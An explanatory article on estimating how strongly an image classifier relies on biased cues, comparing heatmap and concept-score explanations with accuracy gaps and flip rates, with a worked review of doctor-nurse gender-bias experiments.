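# Estimating how biased an image model is from its explanations

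## Biased image classifiers and the explanations used to inspect them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, or doctor or nurse. It learns from labelled examples, and it may come to base its decisions partly on a cue, which is a feature of the image that the task is not about, such as the grass behind a cow or the hairstyle of a nurse. Explanation methods, which produce a heatmap over the image or a score for a human concept, often show that a model uses a cue, but they are poor at showing how much its decisions depend on it, as Tong and Kagal (2020) found in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. Changing the cue and recording what happens to the output gives a better measure.

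### The ball beside the cat

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, deliberately produced a bias of this kind. They took photographs of cats and dogs and pasted a ball into every cat picture, at a random position that never overlapped the cat, but left the dog pictures unchanged. They then trained two networks on these images, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, which had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

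The two networks classified 99% and 97% of the test pictures correctly when the cats appeared with balls, but only 74% and 80% when there were no balls. Versions of the same networks trained on images without added balls got 97% and 89% of the ball-free pictures right, so the photographs themselves were not too hard. A network that detected only balls would label every cat without a ball as a dog, and would be right half the time on a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. Both networks did better than that, so they evidently combined evidence from the ball with evidence from the animal.

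The balls were planted cues, so the experimenters knew where each one was and how closely it correlated with the label. Cues that arise on their own are harder to identify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) gives the example of brain scans, from which networks can infer a patient's sex and race, though clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible. Sometimes it is also unclear whether a feature should count against the model. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, study ship classifiers. A ship's type shows mainly in its superstructure, in deck cranes or stacked containers, but a classifier can reach high accuracy by relying largely on the hull. They leave open whether relying on the hull is a fault when classifying ordinary photographs.

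### From pixels to a decision

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each usually stored as three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional networks, which transform that grid in a series of layers. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, is a typical early example. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across a 224 by 224 pixel crop of the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

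Later layers do much the same to the feature maps of the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. In this network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects. One fifth-layer map responded to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

The last layers condense the activations into one number per class, the class score or logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

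$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

With a score of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the probability of cat is 0.88. Probabilities do not change in proportion to scores. If the cat score drops from 6 to 4 while the dog score stays at 0, the probability of cat only falls from about 0.998 to 0.982, and the predicted class does not change. The size of a change in output therefore depends on whether the output is the score, the probability or the predicted class.

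Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities for each labelled image are from the correct label. The loss is commonly cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Zeiler and Fergus repeated this over 1.3 million images for about twelve days.

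If every cat picture contains a ball and no dog picture does, a weight that raises the cat score in the presence of a ball lowers the loss just as a weight tuned to whiskers does, because nothing in the loss distinguishes cats from balls. A network can also learn an imperfect correlation. Mohammad and Younis planted a cue in the hulls of their ships that had a 90% correlation with the label during training, and an ordinarily trained network learned it. A routine test won't expose the problem, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlation.

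### Heatmaps from gradients

A saliency map gives each part of an image a value for its importance to the model's output. The oldest of the common recipes uses the gradient, the list of numbers that tells how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a classifier so simple that its score is a weighted sum of pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight tells how important the pixel is. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

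$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot, but that pixel did not necessarily contribute much to the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the difference plain with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ alone took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline, to the actual input. For images the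 usual baseline $x'$ is a black picture. The value for pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the class. In practice one brightens the black picture towards the real one in steps (20 to 300 of them, by their account), computes the gradient at each step, averages, and multiplies by the distance the pixel has travelled. In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, the distance is 2, and the attribution comes to 1, as it should.

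Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that its values over all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. If the probability of cat is 0.95 for the photograph and about zero for the black image, the values add up to about 0.95. The part of this sum that falls on the ball should not be read as the ball's contribution, because the sum accounts for the change from a black image to the photograph, which is not the comparison people have in mind when they ask about the ball.

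Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) work further up in the network. Their method, *Grad-CAM*, uses the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to whole objects and parts but still preserve a rough layout of the image. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in that layer and $y^c$ the class score before softmax. The first step averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of the map, which gives one weight per map:

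$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second step adds up the maps with these weights and drops whatever comes out negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one map is active on balls and has a weight of 0.6 for the class cat, while another is active on dog snouts and has a weight of −0.4. The heatmap for cat is positive over the ball and zero over the snout, because the ReLU removes evidence against the class. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software stretches it to the size of the picture.

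### Hiding parts of the image

Gradients predict how a change to the image would affect the classifier's output, but one can also make the change and measure the effect. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In one of their examples, a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

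Selvaraju and colleagues used such occlusion maps as the standard for judging how faithful their Grad-CAM heatmaps were to the network. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps was 0.254, which was higher than for the earlier methods they compared but still weak.

A single square misses cases in which two regions can stand in for each other. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts at once and at random. They draw small grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, shift each by a random amount, and multiply the picture by the resulting mask, so that some areas stay visible and others go dark. The network classifies each of the $N$ masked pictures. The value of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average of the masks $M_i$ at that pixel, weighted by the class probability $f$ that the masked picture received:

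$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(M)\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}(M)$ is the average mask value. $S(\lambda)$ is the mean output over the masks that leave pixel $\lambda$ visible. A pixel with no influence therefore gets roughly the average output over all masks, not zero, and only the differences between pixels are informative. RISE needs no access to the inside of the network.

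### Scores for concepts

Each of these maps explains a single image and can only mark regions in it. Gender has no single location in an image, and understanding a whole class would mean looking through hundreds of maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) instead start from a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images, such as pictures of women. They feed these images and a set of random ones through the network, record the activations at some layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

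The next step takes an image $x$ of the class under study, perhaps nurses, and computes how the class score would respond if the activations $f(x)$ moved slightly along the CAV, $v_C$:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $h_k$ maps the layer's activations to the score of class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the formula's value is positive. A score of 0.9 for "woman" in the class nurse means that moving the activations slightly towards "woman" raises the nurse score for 90% of nurse images. Only the sign counts, so a slight rise and a steep one contribute equally. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the size.

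Any set of images, even a random one, yields some concept activation vector (CAV). As a safeguard, Testing with CAVs (TCAV) repeats the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and accepts a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

### Finding a cue and measuring its weight

The inventors of these methods presented them as ways to find bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image search results to tell doctors from nurses. The Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, which they traced to search results in which most doctors were men and nearly all nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. With TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used network. *Shortcut-Resistant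 CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) also recommends class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, as a principled way to expose such behaviour.

In the doctor-nurse case, knowing that the model used the cue was enough, because the remedy, a better-balanced training set, did not depend on how strong the effect was. Often the strength does matter. Two networks might both give a picture of a cat and a ball a 0.98 probability of cat. When the ball is removed, one drops to 0.93 and the other to 0.20. A heatmap may correctly mark the ball in both cases, but only the second network is unfit for pictures of cats without balls. The networks differ in their reliance on the ball, meaning how much the output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. Tong and Kagal therefore require an explanation method to detect both the cause of a bias and its degree, such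 as a ten percent difference in accuracy that a user can compare with a tolerance.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) concludes from recent studies that a network can represent a concept without relying on it. A simple classifier may detect the concept in a late layer with high accuracy even though the concept has no effect on the network's prediction at that layer. Mohammad and Younis similarly call attribution maps and concept probes correlational, and distinguish them from methods that alter a feature and measure the response.

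The numbers in an explanation might still rise and fall with the model's reliance on a biased feature. One could then estimate the degree of bias from the heatmap's intensity on the ball or from a TCAV score. According to Tong and Kagal, this would require that a model without the bias yield no explanations that point to it, and that the number of such explanations grow steadily as the bias grows. Otherwise, a user of an unfamiliar model would first need an unbiased one for comparison.

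## Deciding what the degree of bias is and obtaining a true value

Checking an estimate of the degree of bias requires a true value to compare it with, and that value depends on the definition of bias. Researchers use at least five quantities: the skew of the training data, the presence of the cue in the model's activations, the subgroup accuracy gap, the worst-group accuracy and the reliance on the cue. A model can have a high value on one and zero on another.

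### Five quantities

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, and let $m$ be $+1$ if a picture contains a ball and $-1$ if it does not. The skew of the training data is the share of training images in which the cue (the ball) agrees with the label, meaning cats with a ball and dogs without one. If there are as many cats as dogs, a skew of 50% means that the ball carries no information about the label, and 100% means that it determines the label. Skew depends only on the data, so one can calculate it before any model exists.

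Researchers measure how present the cue, here a ball, is in one layer's activations by freezing the network and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those activations whether a picture contains the ball. They usually report the probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random picture with the cue higher than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

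The subgroup accuracy gap compares test images of the same class $c$ that differ in the cue:

$$G_c = \mathrm{Acc}(c,\, m=+1) - \mathrm{Acc}(c,\, m=-1)$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of class and cue, $\min_{c,m}\mathrm{Acc}(c,m)$. Both measures require test images labeled for the cue as well as the class. They also compare different pictures, which may differ in more than the ball.

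For reliance, let $x'$ be a copy of the picture $x$ in which only the cue has changed. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, the flip rate is

$$R = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x) \neq \hat{y}(x')\big]$$

One can also average the change in the class probability, $P_c(x) - P_c(x')$, which includes changes too small to alter the prediction. *Inference Dynamics* uses the class score before softmax for the same reason. Flip rates from different papers may have different denominators. Mohammad and Younis, for example, count flips only among images the model classified correctly before the change.

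### A ball with a known weight

A small model shows how these quantities relate. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat when

$$a + b\,m > 0$$

where $a$ is the evidence from the animal and $b$ is the weight of the ball. Among cats, $a$ is spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, with or without a ball in the picture. A quarter of the cats therefore have negative evidence, perhaps because they are blurred or half hidden, and a classifier that ignores balls takes them for dogs.

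The classifier recognises a cat with a ball if $a > -b$ and a cat without one if $a > b$. Adding or removing the ball changes the decision when $a$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. For $b = 0.25$ that interval is 0.5 long, out of a total range of 2, so the flip rate is 25%.

| Weight of the ball, $b$ | Accuracy, cats with ball | Accuracy, cats without ball | Accuracy gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
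| 0 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0% |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 25 points | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 75 points | 75% |

The gap equals the flip rate here because the ball always pushes the decision towards "cat" and the two groups of cats are otherwise alike. If a cue pushed some pictures towards "cat" and others towards "dog", the flips would partly cancel out in the accuracies, and the gap would be smaller than the flip rate.

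A classifier that ignores the ball ($b = 0$) can still have an accuracy gap if the cats without a ball are harder to recognise, with $a$ between −0.75 and 1.25. Perhaps people photograph playing cats in daylight and sleeping cats in the dark. Accuracy is still 75% for cats with a ball but 62.5% for the others, a gap of 12.5 points. The reliance is zero, because adding or removing a ball would not change any decision. The classifier with $b = 0.25$ in the table has the same lower accuracy, 62.5%, but adding or removing a ball changes its decision on a quarter of the cats.

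The gap can also understate the bias. If the ball has a weight of 0.25 and the cats without a ball are easier, with $a$ between 0 and 2, the classifier recognises 87.5% of the cats in both groups. The gap is then zero, yet removing the ball flips 25% of the decisions on cats that had one, and adding a ball flips 12.5% on cats that had none.

Removing the ball lowers the score $a + bm$ by $2b$ for every cat. A second classifier with both $a$ and $b$ twice as large would make the same decisions, but its score would change by twice as much. Raw score changes are therefore hard to compare between models. Flip rates do not have this problem, but in this example the flip rate reaches 100% at $b = 1.5$, so it cannot show any further increase in $b$.

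### Encoding against use

Researchers cannot remove a patient's age from a chest X-ray the way they can cut a ball out of a photograph, so in medical imaging they have often measured the presence of such attributes in the model's activations. This field also provides the best evidence that the presence of an attribute in the activations doesn't mean the model relies on it.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect three findings in chest X-rays, including effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then froze the networks and trained linear probes to predict age from the last layer before the output. The probes were off by 11 to 12 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. So the disease models encoded some information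 about age, though they were not trained to. Their error rates also varied with age, by roughly 11 to 22% per decade. These results do not establish that encoding age caused the uneven errors.

To test whether encoding age makes a model less fair, Brown and colleagues added a second output that predicted age and varied its influence on training. Positive settings encouraged the shared layers to encode age, and negative settings pushed them to discard it. They trained 125 models per dataset, using 25 settings with five random starts each, and compared how much age information each model encoded with how fair it was. They did this on the original data and two altered versions. They made one version more biased by dropping mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the difference in mean age between the two classes from about 3 years to 11. The other version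 was balanced by matching the ages of the two classes.

In the biased data, models that encoded age more strongly were clearly less fair (an absolute rank correlation of 0.67). The correlation was weak in the original data (0.22) and not significant in the balanced data. Brown and colleagues then compared models from the biased and balanced data whose probes were equally accurate, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Despite this, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

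Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain how this can happen using points on a plane that differ in colour and shape. One slanted line separates the colours and another separates the shapes, so each task needs both coordinates but weights them differently. A network trained to recognise colour will pass on both coordinates. A probe can then learn its own weights and recognise every shape, although the network doesn't use shape to decide colour. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity, because a model must encode any attribute it uses but may well encode others that it doesn't use.

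Photographs of faces provide a similar case. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. When almost all the training images followed the rule that blond people are women, a probe recognised gender with an AUC of 0.982. When the training data was nearly balanced, the AUC was still 0.972, even though worst-group accuracy was much higher. With a different network and chest X-rays, however, the AUC for sex fell from 0.877 to 0.758 as the training data became balanced.

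A third approach is to remove the attribute from the activations and measure how much performance falls. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient attributes in six networks that other groups had trained on large image collections. They subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, trained a new disease classifier on what remained, and recorded how much its AUC fell. Probes recognised sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recognise, with a probe AUC of 0.774, yet removing it caused the largest drop of any attribute, 0.018.

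Despite these figures, the models may make some use of sex. After the subtraction, a nonlinear probe could still recognise sex with an AUC of 0.97, so a nonlinear disease classifier might have used it. Also, because of the retraining, the drop in AUC measures how much useful information the attribute adds to the activations, not how much an existing classifier's output would change if the attribute were different.

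Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a closer link between encoding and unfairness in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained thousands of chest X-ray models and, for several combinations of disease and attribute, compared how well a probe predicted the attribute with how much error rates differed between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. Brown and colleagues also found a strong correlation among models trained on the same biased data. A probe may roughly rank such models by bias, but it does not give a degree of bias that carries over to a model with different training data.

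### Accuracy gaps with other causes

Accuracy gaps are closer to what users care about, since they reflect actual errors, but real datasets can also contain groups that are harder to classify, like the harder cats in the example. Glocker and colleagues set their models' decision thresholds so that the models would wrongly declare 20% of patients with some finding to be free of findings. For Black patients in one dataset, the figure was 23%. These patients were also younger than the others on average, and disease frequency differed between groups. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to even out race, age and disease frequency, the figure for Black patients fell to 20%. For effusion, however, some differences remained after the same correction.

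Kim and colleagues found an average AUC gap of 0.069 between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups. In the six networks where they removed the linear information about race, the gap barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they appear in the images, and partly to imprecise estimates for small groups.

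A large skew does not guarantee reliance either. Brown and colleagues also examined a skin disease classifier. In its training data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model's performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade of age. Yet making the model encode more or less age information had no significant effect on this unfairness ($p = 0.07$). The unfairness may instead arise because acne looks different in older patients or because its labels are less reliable. For effusion, by contrast, an age difference of about 3 years was enough to produce a detectable effect. However, a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that there was no effect, and the test was designed to detect whether a model takes a shortcut, not to measure how much the model depends on it.

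Which quantity to use as the true value depends on the purpose. The subgroup accuracy gap suits someone who wants to know which people a model fails, whatever the cause. Someone who wants to know how much the model's decisions depend on the cue has to measure reliance. Worst-group accuracy is often used as a stand-in for reliance, but Mohammad and Younis point out that a model can improve on the rare group through better calibration, or by memorising examples, while its reliance stays the same.

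### Making models with a known degree of bias

Models in everyday use rarely have a known degree of bias, so researchers train their own series of models with different degrees of it. One method varies the share of training images in which cue and label agree. Achara and colleagues used 10,000 training images of faces. In the most skewed set, only 25 were of blond men and 25 of women with other hair colours. They raised both numbers in steps to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, so the share of images in which cue and label disagreed rose from 0.5% to 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose with that share. Tong and Kagal varied the proportions of men and women among doctors and nurses in five steps.

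This method works with naturally occurring cues, but it changes more than the strength of the correlation. A model trained on only 25 images of blond men may do badly on blond men partly because it has seen so few examples, so the accuracy gap may partly reflect scarcity. The supposedly unbiased end of the series may also be biased. Achara and colleagues had only 1,374 images of blond men for their balanced set, compared with 2,500 for each of the other three groups, and they explicitly do not assume that their baseline is free of shortcuts.

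The other method is to plant a cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes models trained at shortcut rates from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with an accuracy gap as the known value for each. Mohammad and Younis planted a cue at a fixed strength in their ship images and used five training methods that suppress such cues to different degrees. Experimenters can produce every picture with and without a planted cue, so they can compute the flip rate directly instead of inferring reliance from accuracy. But planted cues are cleaner than natural ones, so an estimator that works for a coloured patch may not work for a hairstyle.

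In both cases the training recipe sets only the intended degree of bias, so one has to check what the model actually learned. In the ship experiments, the model hardly learned one of the cues, a watermark, because it was so small, despite its strong correlation with the label. The check requires a test set in which the cue is equally common in every class. If 90% of the test cats have a ball, the classifier with $b = 0.5$ gets 95% of the cats right and the one with $b = 0$ gets 75%, so the biased classifier looks better. If half the cats have a ball, both score 75%. The average hides the bias even on balanced images, and only separate accuracies for cats with and without a ball reveal it.

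Each step needs more than one model. In simulations, Brown and colleagues found that the random start of training could strongly affect how much of an attribute a model encoded when the attribute was about as easy to detect as the outcome. They trained five X-ray models at each setting.

### What an estimator must do

Tong and Kagal require an estimator to read zero for an unbiased model and to rise steadily as bias increases. It should also use the same scale for every model, so that equal readings mean equal degrees of bias, and it should separate the effects of different cues. How much each requirement matters depends on whether the goal is to rank models or to decide whether a model is acceptable.

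Imagine an estimator whose reading is always 20 plus 0.6 times the flip rate in percent. For the four classifiers in the table, it gives 20, 35, 50 and 65. This order is correct, which is enough to pick the least biased classifier. But a user who tolerates a flip rate of up to 10% and takes the readings at face value would reject all four, including the one that ignores the ball. A user who knew the formula could calculate that a 10% flip rate corresponds to a reading of 26, but finding the formula requires models whose bias is already known.

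A fixed offset therefore does not change the ranking, as long as it is the same for every model. If networks of another design had an offset of 40, an unbiased network of that design would rank as more biased than the classifier with $b = 0.25$. The age probes of Brown and colleagues had this problem, because equal readings occurred with very different degrees of unfairness. A common scale therefore matters for ranking too when the models differ in design or training data.

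To enforce an acceptance threshold, an estimator has to be accurate near that threshold, but its readings need not keep rising with the bias elsewhere. An estimator whose readings stopped rising at a flip rate of 50% could still enforce a limit of 10%, though it would give the two worst classifiers in the table the same reading. Many papers report a correlation as their main result, which is better evidence that an estimator can rank classifiers than that it can enforce a threshold. *Hide and Seek* reports a correlation of 0.85 between its attributions and the accuracy gap on face images. The correlation would be the same if every attribution were doubled or had a constant added to it, so a user cannot work out from it which attribution corresponds to a gap of ten points.

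How much bias to tolerate is a separate decision. Brown and colleagues accept some use of age, because age affects the risk of many diseases, but they object when using it makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. The tolerance for a model's use of a ball beside a cat can be close to zero.

Separating several cues is difficult because their effects need not add up. Suppose the cats in the example also wear collars, and the ball and the collar each have a weight of 0.75. In pictures that show both, removing either one flips 25% of the decisions, because the other often makes up for it. Removing both flips all of them, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum. In the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, the loss from removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together was about 44% smaller than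 the sum of the three separate losses, since the activations encode them in overlapping ways. The true value for a model with several cues therefore has to include the effects of changing them both separately and together. An estimator that merges the ball and the collar into one number may still rank models correctly by their total bias, but it cannot be used to enforce separate limits for the two cues.

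## A worked test: doctors, nurses and gender

Tong and Kagal tested whether Grad-CAM heatmaps and TCAV scores meet these requirements. They trained classifiers with different degrees of gender bias and compared each one's explanations with its subgroup accuracy gap. Their 2020 workshop paper appears to be the first direct test of whether explanations show how biased a model is. Tong's 2020 MIT master's thesis, *Detecting bias in image classification using model explanations*, covers the same experiments.

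Two earlier studies tested whether explanations give a feature more weight in a network that uses it more, but neither tried to estimate the size of an accuracy gap from an explanation. Kim and colleagues, who invented TCAV, trained four networks on pictures with printed captions and varied how often the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores closely matched how well each network did on pictures without captions. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained ten classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene. They pasted a dog into every picture of one kind of scene for the first classifier, two kinds for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more kinds of scene contain the dog, the less it helps to identify them, and in the tenth classifier it carries no information. When Yang and Kim removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forest, accuracy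 fell by 14 to 21 points in the first six classifiers and hardly changed in the other four.

### The pictures and the five classifiers

In Selvaraju and colleagues' doctor-nurse example, 78% of the doctor pictures in the training data showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. They published a few heatmaps from networks trained before and after they rebalanced the data. In two examples, the first network's heatmap covered the face and hairstyle of a doctor it had misclassified as a nurse, and the second network's covered the white coat and stethoscope. They did not count how often the heatmaps changed in this way.

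Tong and Kagal collected their own pictures through Google image search. The doctor-nurse set has eight subgroups of 200 pictures, one for each combination of profession, gender and skin colour. A second set of the same size shows basketball and volleyball players, divided by gender and jersey colour. Tong and Kagal removed stylised images and any picture that showed, for example, both a man and a woman.

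For each cue, they trained five copies of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and changed only the mix of training pictures. At a ratio of 1:0, all the training doctors were men and all the nurses were women. The other ratios were 3:1, 1:1, 1:3 and 0:1, where 0:1 meant only female doctors and male nurses. Skin colour stayed balanced at every ratio. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained only the later ones, so all five networks produce identical feature maps for a given picture. A Grad-CAM heatmap is a weighted sum of those maps, and only the weights could differ between networks.

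The training mix biased the networks as intended. The 1:0 network recognised 81.0% of male doctors but 62.8% of female ones, and 77.5% of female nurses but 57.0% of male ones. The 0:1 network showed the reverse pattern, recognising 66.7% of male doctors but 86.0% of female ones, and 53.5% of female nurses but 85.9% of male ones. Averaged over the four groups, the 1:0 network scored 69.6% and the balanced one 77.8%. But on test pictures with the same gender ratio as its training data, the 1:0 network scored 79.3%, so an ordinary test would have made it look slightly better than the balanced network.

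Tong and Kagal measured the true degree of bias as the accuracy gap between men and women, averaged over the two classes. For the 1:0 network, the gap is 18.2 points among doctors and 20.5 among nurses, an average of 19.4.

### Deciding which heatmaps indicate bias

Heatmaps must be converted to a number before they can be compared with an accuracy gap. Tong and Kagal did this by sorting them into two groups by hand. They recommend that experts first list the features associated with each cue, so that everyone applies the same standard. Their list for gender contained the face, the head, the hair and headwear typical of one gender. It included hijabs but not surgical caps, which both men and women wear. Tong and Kagal treated a heatmap as indicating bias if the highlighted area significantly overlapped anything on the list, even if it also covered a coat or a stethoscope.

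They examined 50 heatmaps for each combination of class and gender, which makes 200 per network and 1,000 for the five networks. For each heatmap that indicated bias, they also noted whether the network had classified the picture correctly.

The rule can overcount or undercount bias. A highlighted face may mean that the network used glasses or a surgical mask rather than gender. If a network recognised women by their shoes, the rule would count its heatmaps as unbiased. Tong and Kagal recommend including indirect signs such as footwear and accessories, but the only one on the list they used is headwear. They also do not report checking whether two people would sort the same heatmaps in the same way.

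### The four metrics

Let $b_{c,g}$ be the number of heatmaps that indicate bias among the 50 for class $c$ and gender $g$, and let $e_{c,g}$ be the number of those that belong to wrong predictions. The first two metrics add up the counts for all four groups:

$$M_1 = \frac{\sum_{c,g} e_{c,g}}{200}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{\sum_{c,g} b_{c,g}}{200}$$

M2 is the share of heatmaps that indicate bias. M1 is the share of pictures that have both such a heatmap and a wrong prediction.

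M3 looks for a difference between men and women. For each group it takes the error rate among the pictures whose heatmaps indicate bias, and then averages the difference between the genders over the two classes:

$$M_3 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|\frac{e_{c,\text{men}}}{b_{c,\text{men}}} - \frac{e_{c,\text{women}}}{b_{c,\text{women}}}\right|$$

Tong and Kagal explain the purpose with an example. Suppose one group has 5 heatmaps that indicate bias, all from wrong predictions, and another has 20, of which 5 come from wrong predictions. Both groups add the same amount to M1, but only the first seems to suffer from the bias. Their error rates, 100% and 25%, show this difference.

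M4 uses TCAV instead of heatmaps. If $T_{\text{men},c}$ is the TCAV score of the concept "men" for class $c$, then

$$M_4 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|T_{\text{men},c} - T_{\text{women},c}\big|$$

The table gives the published values, all in percent or percentage points.

| Men to women among training doctors | Accuracy gap | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 59.6 | 44.0 |
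| 3:1 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

In the first row, 10 of the heatmaps for male doctors indicated bias, and 3 of these belonged to wrong predictions. The figures were 8 and 7 for female doctors, 11 and 8 for male nurses, and 9 and 1 for female nurses. In total, 38 heatmaps indicated bias and 19 of these belonged to wrong predictions, so M2 is 38/200 = 19.0% and M1 is 19/200 = 9.5%. The error rates were 30% for male doctors and 87.5% for female doctors, a difference of 57.5 points, and 72.7% for male nurses and 11.1% for female nurses, a difference of 61.6 points. M3 is the average of the two differences, 59.6. The TCAV scores for "men" and "women" were 100 and 54 for doctors and 98 and 56 for nurses. These differ by 46 and 42, so M4 is their average, 44.0.

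### How closely the metrics follow the gap

M2 stays between 16% and 20% across the five networks, while the accuracy gap ranges from 2.0 to 25.9 points. M2 is highest for the 3:1 network, whose gap is only 3.7 points. Even the difference between the lowest and highest values, 32 and 40 heatmaps out of 200, is about what could occur by chance between two independent samples of that size. The shared convolutional layers may have contributed to the small variation in M2, because a feature map that responds to faces is equally active in all five networks.

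About one in six of the balanced network's heatmaps, 32 in total, indicated gender bias, even though gender carried no information about the label in its training data. Tong and Kagal conclude that features such as gender always contribute somewhat, and they regard this level as noise that a user could correct for only with an unbiased network for comparison. Someone who had only the 1:0 network would see 38 heatmaps that indicate bias and could not know that 32 would have been there anyway.

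M1 varies more, but it misses most of the errors in the groups that the bias harms. In the 1:0 network, those groups are female doctors and male nurses. Given the network's accuracy on these two groups, their 100 pictures should include about 40 errors, but only 15 errors came with a heatmap that indicated bias. This comparison assumes that the examined pictures were typical.

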